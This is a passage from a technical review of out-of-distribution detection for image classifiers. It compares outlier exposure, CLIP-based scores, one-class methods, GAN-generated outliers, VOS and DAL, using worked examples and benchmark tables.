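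Li and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary images also fell significantly. Zhang and colleagues, whose code and settings Li's team adapted, measured a drop of only 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The drop in accuracy on shifted images is more serious, and a test on ordinary images would not reveal it.

Two other papers criticise the dependence on outside data. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns that training can bias a detector towards the types of outlier it has seen, and *BootOOD* (2025) adds that even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions that near-OOD detection requires. Both papers propose alternatives that need no real outliers, which is a reason to stress these weaknesses, but the results for CIFAR-100 and Places365 support their criticisms.

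### Can a detector tell a shifted cat from a new animal?

Developers can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the original classifier to give answers and using a fine-tuned copy only to flag inputs. This roughly doubles the computation, and the copy may still flag an image of a ship in fog that the original would have labelled correctly.

Changing the score can reduce the confusion between ambiguous inputs and new ones. Suppose the classifier of cats, dogs and horses outputs 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 for a photograph of a cat and a dog together, and 0.507, 0.307 and 0.186 for an aeroplane. The aeroplane has the higher maximum probability, so it looks slightly more ordinary by that score. The cross-entropy from the uniform distribution is 1.78 for the photograph and 1.18 for the aeroplane, so this score correctly ranks the photograph as more ordinary.

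Hendrycks and colleagues tested this score on their fine-tuned classifiers, where it lowered the average FPR95 from 14.0% to 7.5% on TinyImageNet and from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100. The score only partly addresses Li and colleagues' objection, because the classifier may still label a new animal as a cat with high confidence.

Zhang and colleagues run a "full-spectrum" test to measure whether detectors confuse shifted images with new classes. The test counts shifted pictures of known classes as ordinary, so a detector loses points for flagging a blurry photo of a dog. The shifted pictures include distorted photographs, images in other artistic styles and a newly collected set of ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues report that the test is a significant challenge for all current approaches, so the problem isn't specific to outlier exposure.

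Some methods aim to improve both accuracy on shifted images and detection of new classes. *ClusterMine* (2025), a paper on detection without labels, cites one that uses "wild data" for both purposes. Wild data are unlabelled inputs collected where a model is in use, and they can include ships in fog as well as new objects. Applying plain outlier exposure to all of them would train the network to give uncertain predictions for the ships too, so such a method has to separate the two groups during training.

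Another approach describes the outliers in words. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned images that can score how well a picture matches a phrase. MCM, a common detector for CLIP, flags a picture if even its best match among the known class names is weak. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also uses a language model to suggest names for possible outlier classes. If the known classes are "cat" and "dog", the detector can then flag a picture of an aeroplane because it matches "aeroplane", without relying only on poor matches to "cat" and "dog".

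On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings of ImageNet's classes, MCM's performance fell significantly, while the version with imagined outlier names still did well. That version probably held up because a drawing of a cat still matches "cat" better than the name of an unrelated object. This suggests that a detector can reject new classes without rejecting new styles. But the result depends on the language model suggesting suitable names, and it doesn't show that fine-tuning a network on outlier images would work as well.

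### ImageNet and vision-language models

Zhang and colleagues left outlier exposure out of their tests on the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 classes. When the ordinary data are so varied, it is hard to find training outliers that don't overlap with the test outliers, and no method that trains on outliers had shown success at that scale. Tamang and colleagues later used all 1,000 classes, but with images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The strong 2018 results therefore don't show how well outlier exposure works on full-size ImageNet.

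At this scale, much recent work starts from CLIP and doesn't train on outlier images. NegLabel, for example, compares each image with the known class names and with many "negative" labels for other things. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that NegLabel reaches an average AUROC of 0.948 with ImageNet as the ordinary data, ranging from 0.906 on textures to 0.997 on plants. Zhang and colleagues class both of those test sets as far-OOD, so the average gives little evidence of how well NegLabel detects new classes that closely resemble known ones. On their near-OOD sets for large-scale images, the method with imagined outlier names raised AUROC by 2.2 percentage points over MCM.

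Training CLIP-based detectors on real outliers seems to help little. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) reviews detectors that learn text prompts for CLIP and reports that external outliers, whether or not they relate to the task, have produced only marginal gains. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) lists auxiliary outliers as one established approach to CLIP-based detection but uses only ordinary data. CLIP has already learned from a vast range of images and captions, so an auxiliary set may add less.

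That training also makes it difficult to check whether a kind of input is unseen. Hendrycks and colleagues could remove overlapping images from their auxiliary set, but developers who download a backbone usually can't do the same with its pretraining data. Li and colleagues found a clear example among 54 ImageNet classifiers. Those first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, a test set drawn from that collection, although their accuracy on ordinary images nearly matched that of comparable models.

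Researchers are still developing methods that train on real outliers. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduce RecOE, which uses the backbone's features instead of the classifier's output to decide which inputs to flag. RecOE learns two sets of directions in feature space, one that captures how ordinary inputs vary and one that captures how the auxiliary outliers vary. It then approximates each new input's features using each set alone. The score is the error with the outlier directions minus the error with the ordinary ones, and RecOE flags inputs with low scores. Training updates the backbone as well as the directions.

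In a simplified case with three features, suppose that ordinary inputs vary only along the first and auxiliary outliers only along the second.

| Input's features | Error with ordinary directions | Error with outlier directions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Auxiliary outlier, (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unseen kind, (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unseen kind, (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

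With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the unseen kind at (0, 0, 1), even though nothing in training used the third feature. A linear head that gave this feature zero weight would have ignored it. Shen and colleagues report significant gains over recent methods on several benchmarks. But RecOE accepts the unseen kind in the last row, because it has the same features as an ordinary input. To detect it, the backbone would have to learn a feature that separates the two. It can learn that feature from auxiliary outliers only if some of them differ from ordinary inputs in the same way.

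## When are a few examples enough?

A few hundred flagged examples can be enough to detect many unseen kinds of input if the ordinary inputs are all of one narrow type and the flagged examples are varied. A few examples can also be enough if the detector only has to catch kinds it was trained on. The evidence for both cases comes from images. Random outliers help much less when invalid inputs differ from ordinary ones only in small details.

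### A few hundred random photographs

The best evidence comes from one-class detection, where all the ordinary images belong to a single class. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) used 30 ImageNet classes. Each class takes a turn as the ordinary one, and the detector has to flag the other 29. When airliners are ordinary, for example, it has to flag acorns and volcanoes. It trains on airliners and on random photographs from ImageNet-22K. The researchers removed ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes from those photographs, so the training outliers include none of the 29 test classes. The scores below are averages over the 30 classes.

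The detector was a plain binary classifier with no pretraining. With only 64 random photographs as outliers, it beat the best earlier method, which had an AUROC of 0.857 and used tens of thousands of outliers. On CIFAR-10, it was competitive with the best methods that use no outliers when it had 128 of them.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) repeats the ImageNet test against CSI, a stronger competitor that learns from ordinary images alone and scores 0.916. The classifier needed about 256 outliers to beat CSI.

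These are few examples but not few kinds, because nearly all of 64 random photographs from ImageNet-22K come from different classes.

Training also gave the outliers a lot of weight. Each batch contained 128 ordinary images and 128 outliers, with outliers repeated when fewer than 128 were available. Random crops, flips and colour changes made the repeats differ. By contrast, Larson and colleagues trained their intent classifiers on 150 ordinary queries for every flagged one. An earlier paper tried a similar classifier on the same ImageNet task and reported an AUROC of only 0.561. Ruff and colleagues suggest unbalanced batches as one possible reason for the low score, but they couldn't check because the earlier code isn't public.

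Liznerski and colleagues also tested other kinds of images, this time with large sets of outliers. In the table, the detector trained without outliers is Deep SVDD, which learns to place ordinary images close to one point in feature space and flags images that land far from it.

| Ordinary images | Source of outliers | AUROC without outliers | AUROC of binary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 30 classes | Other ImageNet classes | 0.611 | 0.977 |
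| CIFAR-10 | Small images from the web | 0.648 | 0.961 |
| Bird species | ImageNet-22K | 0.590 | 0.841 |
| Textures | ImageNet-22K | 0.568 | 0.733 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | CIFAR-100 in greyscale | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Handwritten letters | 0.976 | 0.984 |

Outliers helped most on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. But Deep SVDD is a weak baseline there, since CSI scores 0.943 on CIFAR-10 without outliers. The classifier did worse on textures and on birds, where it has to tell one species from 199 others.

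The classifier did even worse on MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured goods where the normal images might show intact screws and the anomalies damaged ones. With all of ImageNet-22K as outliers, it scored about 0.66, while the best specialised methods score about 0.99. The number of outliers made little difference. A network can tell screws from cats and trucks without learning what a damaged screw looks like.

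### Pretrained backbones

The networks above learned from scratch, so their success with few outliers doesn't depend on a strong backbone. But a strong backbone can make outliers unnecessary. Liznerski and colleagues gave CLIP only the name of the ordinary class and checked whether each picture matched "a photo of a [class name]" better than "a photo of something". Without further training, CLIP scored 0.999 on the 30 ImageNet classes and 0.985 on CIFAR-10, better than the classifiers trained on large sets of outliers.

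But outliers still helped where CLIP was weaker to begin with. Its AUROC on handwritten digits was only 0.590, and fine-tuning it with digits as ordinary images and letters as outliers raised that to 0.960. On textures, fine-tuning with outliers raised AUROC from 0.902 to 0.946.

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, which may include pictures of the anomalies in these tests. Liznerski and colleagues raise this problem but cite a check by CLIP's developers, who found that removing overlapping images barely lowered average performance on other tasks.

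### Why a narrow ordinary class helps

Liznerski and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the ordinary images came from all but one of the classes and the detector had to flag the class left out. The classifier needed more outliers to do well in this setting.

One explanation is that when the accepted inputs form a narrow class, a head can easily learn to recognise them and flag everything else. Suppose a calculator accepts only divisions by 7. A head trained to flag a few random sums could learn to flag anything that doesn't end in "÷ 7". This rule also catches 84 ÷ 0 and √−9, even if neither was in the training set. If the calculator accepts every valid sum, its ordinary inputs have no such simple description, and the head may learn to recognise the flagged examples instead.

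This explanation fits the most surprising result, in which Ruff and colleagues took their outliers from a single CIFAR-100 class. A network might learn only to tell automobiles from beavers, yet it was competitive at detecting non-automobile images from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, which don't include beavers. Adding more classes of outliers improved detection further, but Liznerski and colleagues conclude from the same experiment that variety matters less than one might expect.

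Kong and Ramanan also trained their pixel classifiers on one kind of outlier, but several of the classifiers tended to rate unseen kinds as more ordinary than the ordinary images. Their ordinary images covered 200 classes instead of one. Their outliers also came from other datasets, so a network could separate the two groups by cues such as the plain background of a handwritten digit. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both sets of small colour photographs from the same web collection, so a network that has to tell automobiles from beavers gets less help from differences between datasets and has to rely more on what the images show.

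### One outlier, chosen well or badly

With very few outliers, the binary classifier did worse than the hypersphere classifier, which also keeps the ordinary inputs close together. The hypersphere classifier modifies Deep SAD, an earlier method for learning from a few known anomalies. Both methods train a network to place ordinary images near a central point and known anomalies far from it.

The hypersphere classifier treats exp(−r²) as the probability that an image is ordinary, where r is the image's distance from the centre. The training loss is r² for an ordinary image and −log(1 − exp(−r²)) for an outlier. At r² = 0.1, the probability is 0.90, and the loss is 0.1 for an ordinary image and 2.35 for an outlier. At r² = 3, the probability is 0.05, and the loss is 3 for an ordinary image and 0.05 for an outlier.

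Distance can catch inputs that a linear head misses. In the earlier two-feature example, the linear head caught division by zero, at (1, 0), but missed √−9, at (0, 1). With the centre at (0, 0), where the ordinary sums are, both invalid inputs are at distance 1, so the distance rule gives each the same 0.37 probability of being ordinary. This result is not guaranteed when training also changes the features, as it does here, because the network may learn to place √−9 near the centre.

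The hypersphere classifier beat the binary one when trained on fewer than about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and fewer than about 32 on ImageNet and the bird images. On both MNIST datasets, the hypersphere classifier did well with a single outlier, while the binary classifier needed many.

Liznerski and colleagues then searched for the best and worst single outlier for each class. With the best outliers, the hypersphere classifier averaged 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and 0.793 on ten ImageNet classes, while the binary classifier averaged 0.699 and 0.755. For the hypersphere classifier, a single best outlier worked about as well as 32 random ones.

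Developers couldn't choose outliers this way in practice, because the search ranked images by their results on the test anomalies and trained and tested networks for more than 3,000 candidates per class. Even the best result, 0.793, is far below the 0.916 that CSI reached on all 30 ImageNet classes without outliers.

The worst outliers reversed the ranking, reducing the hypersphere classifier's AUROC to 0.433 on CIFAR-10 and the binary classifier's to 0.263 on ImageNet. Deep SVDD, which is essentially the hypersphere classifier without outliers, scored 0.648 on CIFAR-10. The training settings differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that one badly chosen flagged example can be worse than none.

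The worst outliers more often had colours similar to those of the ordinary images. The earlier finding that outliers close to the ordinary classes are useful came from large sets, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A single outlier that resembles the ordinary images differs from them in only a few ways, and other anomalies may not share those differences.

Ruff and colleagues suggest that a few photographs are so informative because each contains cues at many scales, from overall colour to fine texture. To test this, they blurred the 64 outliers in the ImageNet experiment, and even slight blurring made detection worse. But they didn't blur the ordinary images, so the network could learn to flag blurry pictures, a shortcut that fails on sharp anomalies.

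A later test by Liznerski and colleagues avoids this problem by removing most fine detail from every training and test image. On CIFAR-10, the best single outlier then gave 0.775 with the hypersphere classifier and 0.685 with the binary one, nearly the same as before. Fine detail was therefore not essential to those results, although a single hand-picked outlier may work differently from 64 random ones.

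### Number and variety

Larger random samples from a broad collection are also more varied, so they can't show whether the number of examples or their variety matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues came closer to separating the two by applying outlier exposure to a CIFAR-10 classifier, using outliers from 10, 30 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes.

Here they used AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, to measure detection of outliers instead of errors. AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. Their tests had one outlier for every five ordinary images, so random scores would give an AUPR of about 17%.

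| Training outliers | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Going from 10 to 30 classes improved AUPR by 6.6 points, the next 20 classes added only 0.2, and further classes barely helped. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so the first increase may also have tripled the number of images from 5,000 to 15,000. The researchers don't say whether they kept the number of images fixed.

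A second result makes variety the more likely explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues used only 50,000 outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and found a negligible loss in performance. CIFAR-100's whole training set also has 50,000 images, yet AUPR levelled off at about 85%. The same number of images therefore seems to work better when they come from a broader collection. The comparison is rough because CIFAR-100 is normally one of the test sets for this classifier, so the two averages may not cover the same tests.

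With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, outlier exposure hardly improved on the baseline. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only ten classes. Ten classes of outliers had helped a lot when the ordinary data also had ten classes, so broader ordinary data may require more kinds of outlier. This would fit the results on one-class detection. But some CIFAR-10 classes closely resemble CIFAR-100 classes, which may also have made them poor outliers.

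Once a collection is broad, its source may matter less. For a film review classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. Average AUROC rose only from 0.893 to 0.901.

### When the test repeats the training kinds

Variety in the training examples matters less if the detector will be used on the same kinds of input. In a further experiment, Kong and Ramanan trained a binary head to flag outlier pixels in Cityscapes street scenes. The dataset labels 19 classes, such as roads and cars, and puts everything else, including pushchairs and bridges, under "other". These "other" pixels were the outliers in training and testing, so most kinds of outlier in the test images had probably appeared in training.

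The researchers compared the binary head with a detector that never trains on real outliers. This detector learns to distinguish the features of ordinary pixels from artificial features, although the researchers used a few real outliers to choose which version to keep. The binary head did worse than this detector when trained with outlier pixels from about 10 images, but better with about 50. With all 2,965 training images, the head's AUROC was 0.861, compared with 0.709 for the other detector.

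That detector was not hard to beat, since the plain softmax score reached 0.721. Fifty images also provide far more than fifty examples, because each contains about two million pixels. But many of the outlier pixels belong to the same object, so there are far fewer independent examples than pixels.

The head used features from a trained segmentation network as input. A version that used the raw image instead needed more outlier images before its performance levelled off, but with enough of them the two performed about equally well. Good features therefore reduced the number of examples the head needed for these kinds of outliers.

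### Inferring a missing case from other cases

Outside detection, some networks have partly worked out cases missing from their training data. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small language-model-style networks on chains of two operations. The seven possible operations give 49 ordered pairs, and each network trained on 48 of them.

For example, the input might be 12, 10, 1, 7 and 8. The network has to find two operations that turn 12, 10 and 1 into 7, then replace the 1 with 8 and work out the new result. One solution is XOR followed by OR, which both compare numbers bit by bit. 12 XOR 10 is 6, and 6 OR 1 is 7, so the new result is 6 OR 8, which is 14.

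On four held-out pairs that Gray analysed in detail, the network's average accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%. The best simple method based on similarity to training examples reached at most 18%. The network did more than copy similar cases, but it didn't fully solve the held-out pairs. When Gray removed the intermediate steps from the training answers, accuracy fell to between 6% and 33%.

Generalising to a held-out pair of operations is much easier than what most detector heads need to do. If XOR followed by OR is missing from training, the network still trains on XOR followed by each of the six other operations, and on OR after each of six others, so the held-out pair is a new combination of familiar parts. But for a head trained only on division by zero, the square root of a negative number isn't a combination of anything in its flagged examples.

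Gray's other experiment shows how a network can get indirect evidence about a missing case. The task was to predict how a row of zeros and ones changes over time, where each new value depends on nearby values. Gray never directly corrected the network's predictions for 8 of the 32 local patterns. When the network learned to predict only one step ahead, it got 63.1% of the predictions for these patterns right, about the same as always giving their most common answer. When it learned to predict four steps, a mistake on one of these patterns caused errors in later values that Gray did correct, and accuracy on the 8 patterns rose to 96.7%.

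A standard detector head gets no such feedback. It scores each input separately, so a wrong score for √−9 wouldn't affect its loss on any division by zero.

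## Can a detector do without real flagged examples?

A detector can often catch unfamiliar inputs without training on real flagged examples, but it has no reliable way to catch an undefined input that looks ordinary. Developers can train a head on artificial outliers, or skip the head and use a score that measures how unfamiliar an input is or how unsure the main model is about it. For some of these methods, they still need a few real outliers to choose the settings.

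### Training a head against a generator

Kong and Ramanan built their plain binary heads, which did worse on outlier datasets they had not trained on, as a baseline for their own method, OpenGAN. It adds artificial outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial example. The discriminator D outputs the probability that an example is ordinary, and after training it serves as the detector head. The training objective has three terms:

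(average of log D(x) over ordinary inputs) + λ₁ × (average of log(1 − D(x)) over real outliers) + λ₂ × (average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z).

Updates to the head raise this total, and updates to the generator lower it. Suppose the head gives a generated example a 0.6 probability of being ordinary, so its term in the third average is log 0.4, or −0.92. If an update to the head cuts that probability to 0.3, the term rises to −0.36. If an update to the generator instead raises the probability to 0.8, the term falls to −1.61. The generator therefore keeps producing outliers that are hard for the current head. Setting λ₂ = 0 gives the plain binary head, and setting λ₁ = 0 gives an ordinary GAN trained without real outliers, which Kong and Ramanan call OpenGAN-0.

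The generator can produce features instead of images, because the head takes only features as input. In the main version, the generator turns 64 random numbers into a list of 512 features like those from the ResNet-18 backbone. Each of the two networks takes up about two megabytes.

The table shows AUROC for the same 16 pairings of outlier datasets as before, with TinyImageNet as the ordinary data. For OpenGAN-0, a "seen" dataset is one the researchers used to choose a checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training).

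| Head on backbone features | Seen datasets | Unseen datasets | All 16 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain binary head | 0.991 | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| OpenGAN-0 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.984 |
| OpenGAN | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

The generated features cut the gap between seen and unseen datasets from 0.10 to 0.02. They helped most where the plain head was weakest, raising AUROC from 0.699 to 0.973 for a head trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on street scenes. Adding real outliers to the training data made almost no difference. Part of the improvement may not require a generator, because a Gaussian mixture, which models how the ordinary features are distributed, averaged 0.945 on the same task without training on any outliers.

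OpenGAN-0 still depends on real outliers, because developers need them to decide when to stop training, and too much training can ruin the head. If the generator became perfect, its features would have the same distribution as those of ordinary inputs. The head's best output for all of these features would then be 1/(1 + λ₂), or 0.5 when λ₂ is 1, and the training would not determine its output for other inputs.

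Kong and Ramanan tried using the last checkpoint and the one with the lowest training error, but neither worked. They also found no correlation between how well a checkpoint separated ordinary examples from generated ones and how well it separated them from real outliers. They therefore used a validation set containing real outliers to choose checkpoints. These outliers can differ in kind from the test outliers. When they used handwritten digits to choose the checkpoint, OpenGAN-0 still scored 0.934 on street scenes. Real outliers in the training set may partly replace this step, since the full OpenGAN's scores in the table come from its last checkpoint.

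Digits and street scenes differ from TinyImageNet in obvious ways. In a harder test, Kong and Ramanan treated 20 TinyImageNet classes as ordinary and the other 180 as outliers. OpenGAN-0 scored 0.907, compared with 0.692 for the distance to the nearest training image and 0.577 for the highest softmax probability. However, these scores come from the validation images, which the researchers also seem to have used to choose the checkpoint, so 0.907 may be too high.

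OpenGAN-0 scored only 0.709 in the earlier test on Cityscapes street scenes, where real outliers clearly helped. The full OpenGAN reached 0.761 with outlier pixels from ten training images, 0.849 with 50 and 0.885 with about 2,900. The 0.885 is only slightly above the plain head's 0.861, but with about ten images the plain head did worse than OpenGAN-0. The generated features were therefore most useful when real outliers were scarce.

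To see what the generator was producing, the researchers found the real image patch whose features were closest to those of each generated example. Many of these patches showed bridges and the backs of traffic signs, which belong to none of the 19 labelled classes. A version that generated pixels produced patches with realistic colours but scored only 0.549, so realism was evidently not what made generated examples useful for training the head.

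### Generated outliers compared with real ones

Hendrycks and colleagues compared outlier exposure with a 2018 GAN method by Lee and colleagues, which generates images near the classifier's decision boundary and trains the classifier to give them low confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues found that synthetic outliers worked less well than real, varied photographs. Unlike outlier exposure, the GAN method was tuned separately for each kind of test outlier, with Lee and colleagues using samples of that kind to adjust both the GAN and the classifier.

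However, Lee and colleagues had reported that for CIFAR classifiers, a GAN can be a better source of outliers than a real dataset such as SVHN. The two findings are compatible because SVHN contains only house numbers, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used a huge collection of web images. Generated outliers may therefore be better than one narrow kind of real outlier but worse than a broad collection. The OpenGAN results fit this pattern, since each plain head had trained on a single outlier dataset.

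*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* provides another such comparison. Its researchers trained a GAN to produce images that look similar to ordinary ones but belong to no known class. They added one term to the generator's loss that penalises images that look different from the training images, as measured by a network whose similarity scores correlate well with human judgements. A second term rewards disagreement among six classifiers trained on the ordinary data.

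Disagreement here means the entropy of the classifiers' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If one classifier assigns all its probability to "cat" and another assigns all of its probability to "dog", the average prediction is half and half, with an entropy of 0.69. Each individual prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both classifiers output half and half, the disagreement is 0. The measure therefore distinguishes images on which the classifiers' predictions conflict from images on which every classifier is uncertain. The researchers kept CIFAR-100 images with a disagreement between 0.4 and 0.8, because images above that range were too unlike the originals and images below it might belong to a known class.

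They then applied outlier exposure to CIFAR-100 classifiers with different sets of outliers. The table gives AUROC on TinyImageNet, which no classifier had trained on.

| Training outliers | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | 0.818 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.831 | 0.830 |
| Generated images close to CIFAR-100 | 0.844 | 0.856 |

The classifiers learned more from outliers closer to the ordinary classes, although the difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was tiny for Wide ResNet. The generated images also helped the classifiers detect distant outliers. On house numbers, ResNet-50 scored 0.870 after training on the generated images, 0.830 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.810 without outliers. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

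These images don't show recognisable objects. Their ImageNet counterparts contain patches of the original classes in a strange order. A network that learns to be uncertain about them can't rely on familiar patches alone, which may explain why they are useful. But the paper is a preprint marked as preliminary, and it compares the generated images with only two narrow real datasets, not a broad web collection.

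### Outliers at the edge of each class

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), which Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, creates artificial outliers without a generator network or outlier images. It fits a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the backbone's features for each known class. It then draws points from these distributions, keeps the least likely ones as outliers, and trains the network to tell them from ordinary features.

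Suppose a class has a single feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If VOS keeps only points more than three standard deviations from the mean, it keeps about three in every thousand, and values such as 3.2 and −3.1 become outliers. With many features, the outliers form a shell around each class. An invalid input outside the shell may be caught, but one inside it looks like a member of the class.

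### The worst outliers within a set distance

In *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) start with a real auxiliary set of outliers, as outlier exposure does, and make the outliers harder. Their method, DAL, considers distributions of outliers within a set distance of the auxiliary ones and trains on the one that gives the current network the highest loss. This is useful when developers have outliers but none of the kinds they expect to meet.

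DAL covers every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the auxiliary one. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average amount by which we have to move the examples of one to turn it into the other. If the auxiliary outliers have feature values 0 and 2 and the real ones have 5 and 7, we have to move the auxiliary ones by 5 on average, so the distance is 5.

Searching through all these distributions is impossible, but an equivalent form of the problem needs only a search around each auxiliary example. DAL adds a small change p to the example's features and adjusts p in ten steps to maximise

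(outlier loss after the change) − γ × (size of p).

DAL raises γ if the average change exceeds ρ, which penalizes large changes more heavily, and lowers γ if the average change is smaller than ρ. It then trains the network to give nearly uniform predictions for the altered features.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the network's risk, which is its average loss on ordinary inputs plus α times its average loss on real outliers. With high probability, the risk is no greater than the sum of three parts:

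- the lowest risk that any setting of the network's weights could achieve against the worst outliers within distance ρ
- α times the loss's sensitivity to changes in the input, times the distance by which the real outliers lie beyond ρ
- a sampling error that, under suitable conditions, shrinks as the numbers of ordinary examples and auxiliary outliers grow.

If the real outliers lie within ρ, the middle part is zero. Suppose instead that they are at a distance of 5, ρ is 3, α is 1, and the loss can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. The middle part is then 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 1. It grows in proportion to the distance beyond ρ, so the guarantee weakens as the outliers get farther away and eventually becomes useless. The detector may still work on such outliers, but the theorem no longer gives a good reason to expect it.

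Increasing ρ shrinks the middle part but can raise the first one. The altered outliers may come so close to ordinary inputs that the network can't be uncertain about the outliers and still confident about the ordinary inputs. In the experiments, training could easily fail when ρ was 100 and the search took large steps, and the researchers settled on a ρ of 10. Nobody can check in advance whether 10 is enough, because measuring the distance to the real outliers requires a sample of them. The practical search also only approximates the one in the theorem, since ten steps may not find the worst change.

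DAL nevertheless improved on outlier exposure in tests with the same auxiliary web images. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, DAL accepted an average of 29.7% of outliers over five test sets, compared with 43.1% for outlier exposure. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, DAL accepted 25.5%, compared with 29.4%. The gain was much smaller in this second test, which is closer to the problem of undefined inputs because the outliers resemble the ordinary images.

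### Scores that need no outliers

Other detectors compute a number for each input and flag the input when that number is too high. In the table, p_k(x) is the probability the classifier gives to class k, f_k(x) is its score for that class before the softmax, and φ(x) is the list of features. For the Mahalanobis distance, μ_k is the average of the features for class k, and Σ describes how the features of ordinary inputs vary around these averages.

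| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | −max p_k(x) | How unsure the classifier is about the best class |
| Energy | −log(exp f₁(x) + … + exp f_K(x)) | How little total support the known classes get |
| Mahalanobis distance | min over k of (φ(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_k) | Squared distance to the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance from φ(x) to the closest training features | How isolated the input is |
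| One-class model (Deep SVDD) | ‖φ(x) − c‖² | Squared distance from a single centre c for all ordinary inputs |

Energy uses information that the softmax discards. Suppose a classifier gives three classes scores of 5, 1 and 1 for one input and 2, −2 and −2 for another. The differences between the scores are the same, so the highest probability is 0.96 in both cases. The energy is −5.04 for the first input and −2.04 for the second, so a detector that uses energy is more likely to flag the second.

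The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which ordinary inputs vary more. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 among ordinary inputs and another has a standard deviation of 1, a three-unit change in the first adds 0.09 to the squared distance, while the same change in the second adds 9. This helps if outliers differ in ways that ordinary inputs rarely do, but it can hide a difference in a feature that already varies a lot.

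Wang and colleagues compared most of these scores on the same type of network. The table shows the percentage of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so lower is better. The last column averages the results from five test sets, including two not shown.

| Method | House numbers | Textures | Scenes (Places365) | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.9% | 59.7% | 60.2% | 50.1% |
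| Energy | 35.2% | 52.5% | 40.1% | 33.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 12.2% | 15.2% | 68.8% | 46.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.6% | 37.6% | 41.7% | 33.4% |
| VOS | 36.6% | 52.8% | 39.6% | 33.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 2.4% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| DAL | 0.8% | 2.3% | 7.7% | 2.7% |

Every score is much better than guessing, which would accept 95% of outliers, but none is best on every dataset. The Mahalanobis distance is the best score on house numbers and textures and the worst on scenes. It was also uneven in Kong and Ramanan's experiments, with an AUROC of 0.961 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.513 on street scenes. A developer without real outliers can't tell which score to choose.

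VOS did no better than plain energy here, and it did worse when CIFAR-100 was the ordinary data, accepting 73.8% of outliers compared with 69.8% for energy. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, so they aren't conclusive about VOS. The two methods that trained on real web images did much better, although those images may resemble some of the test outliers.

Glavin (2009), in *A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data*, used one-class models to identify hazardous chlorinated solvents from their Raman spectra, which record how a material scatters light. Every other substance counts as an outlier, and no training set can represent them all. Glavin calls test outliers "unexpected" when they come from a different distribution than the training outliers. The experiments showed the drawbacks of conventional classifiers on such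 outliers, and Glavin considers one-class models more robust to them.

Glavin cites earlier work that recommends one-class models because suitable training data are missing, not because they perform better overall. Deep SVDD, a one-class model, was far behind the binary classifier on natural photographs.

### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that distance in feature space measures whether an input's features are unusual, and that the softmax score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. An input that does can still have ordinary features and receive a confident label.

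To demonstrate this, they trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), then gave it pictures of dogs. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

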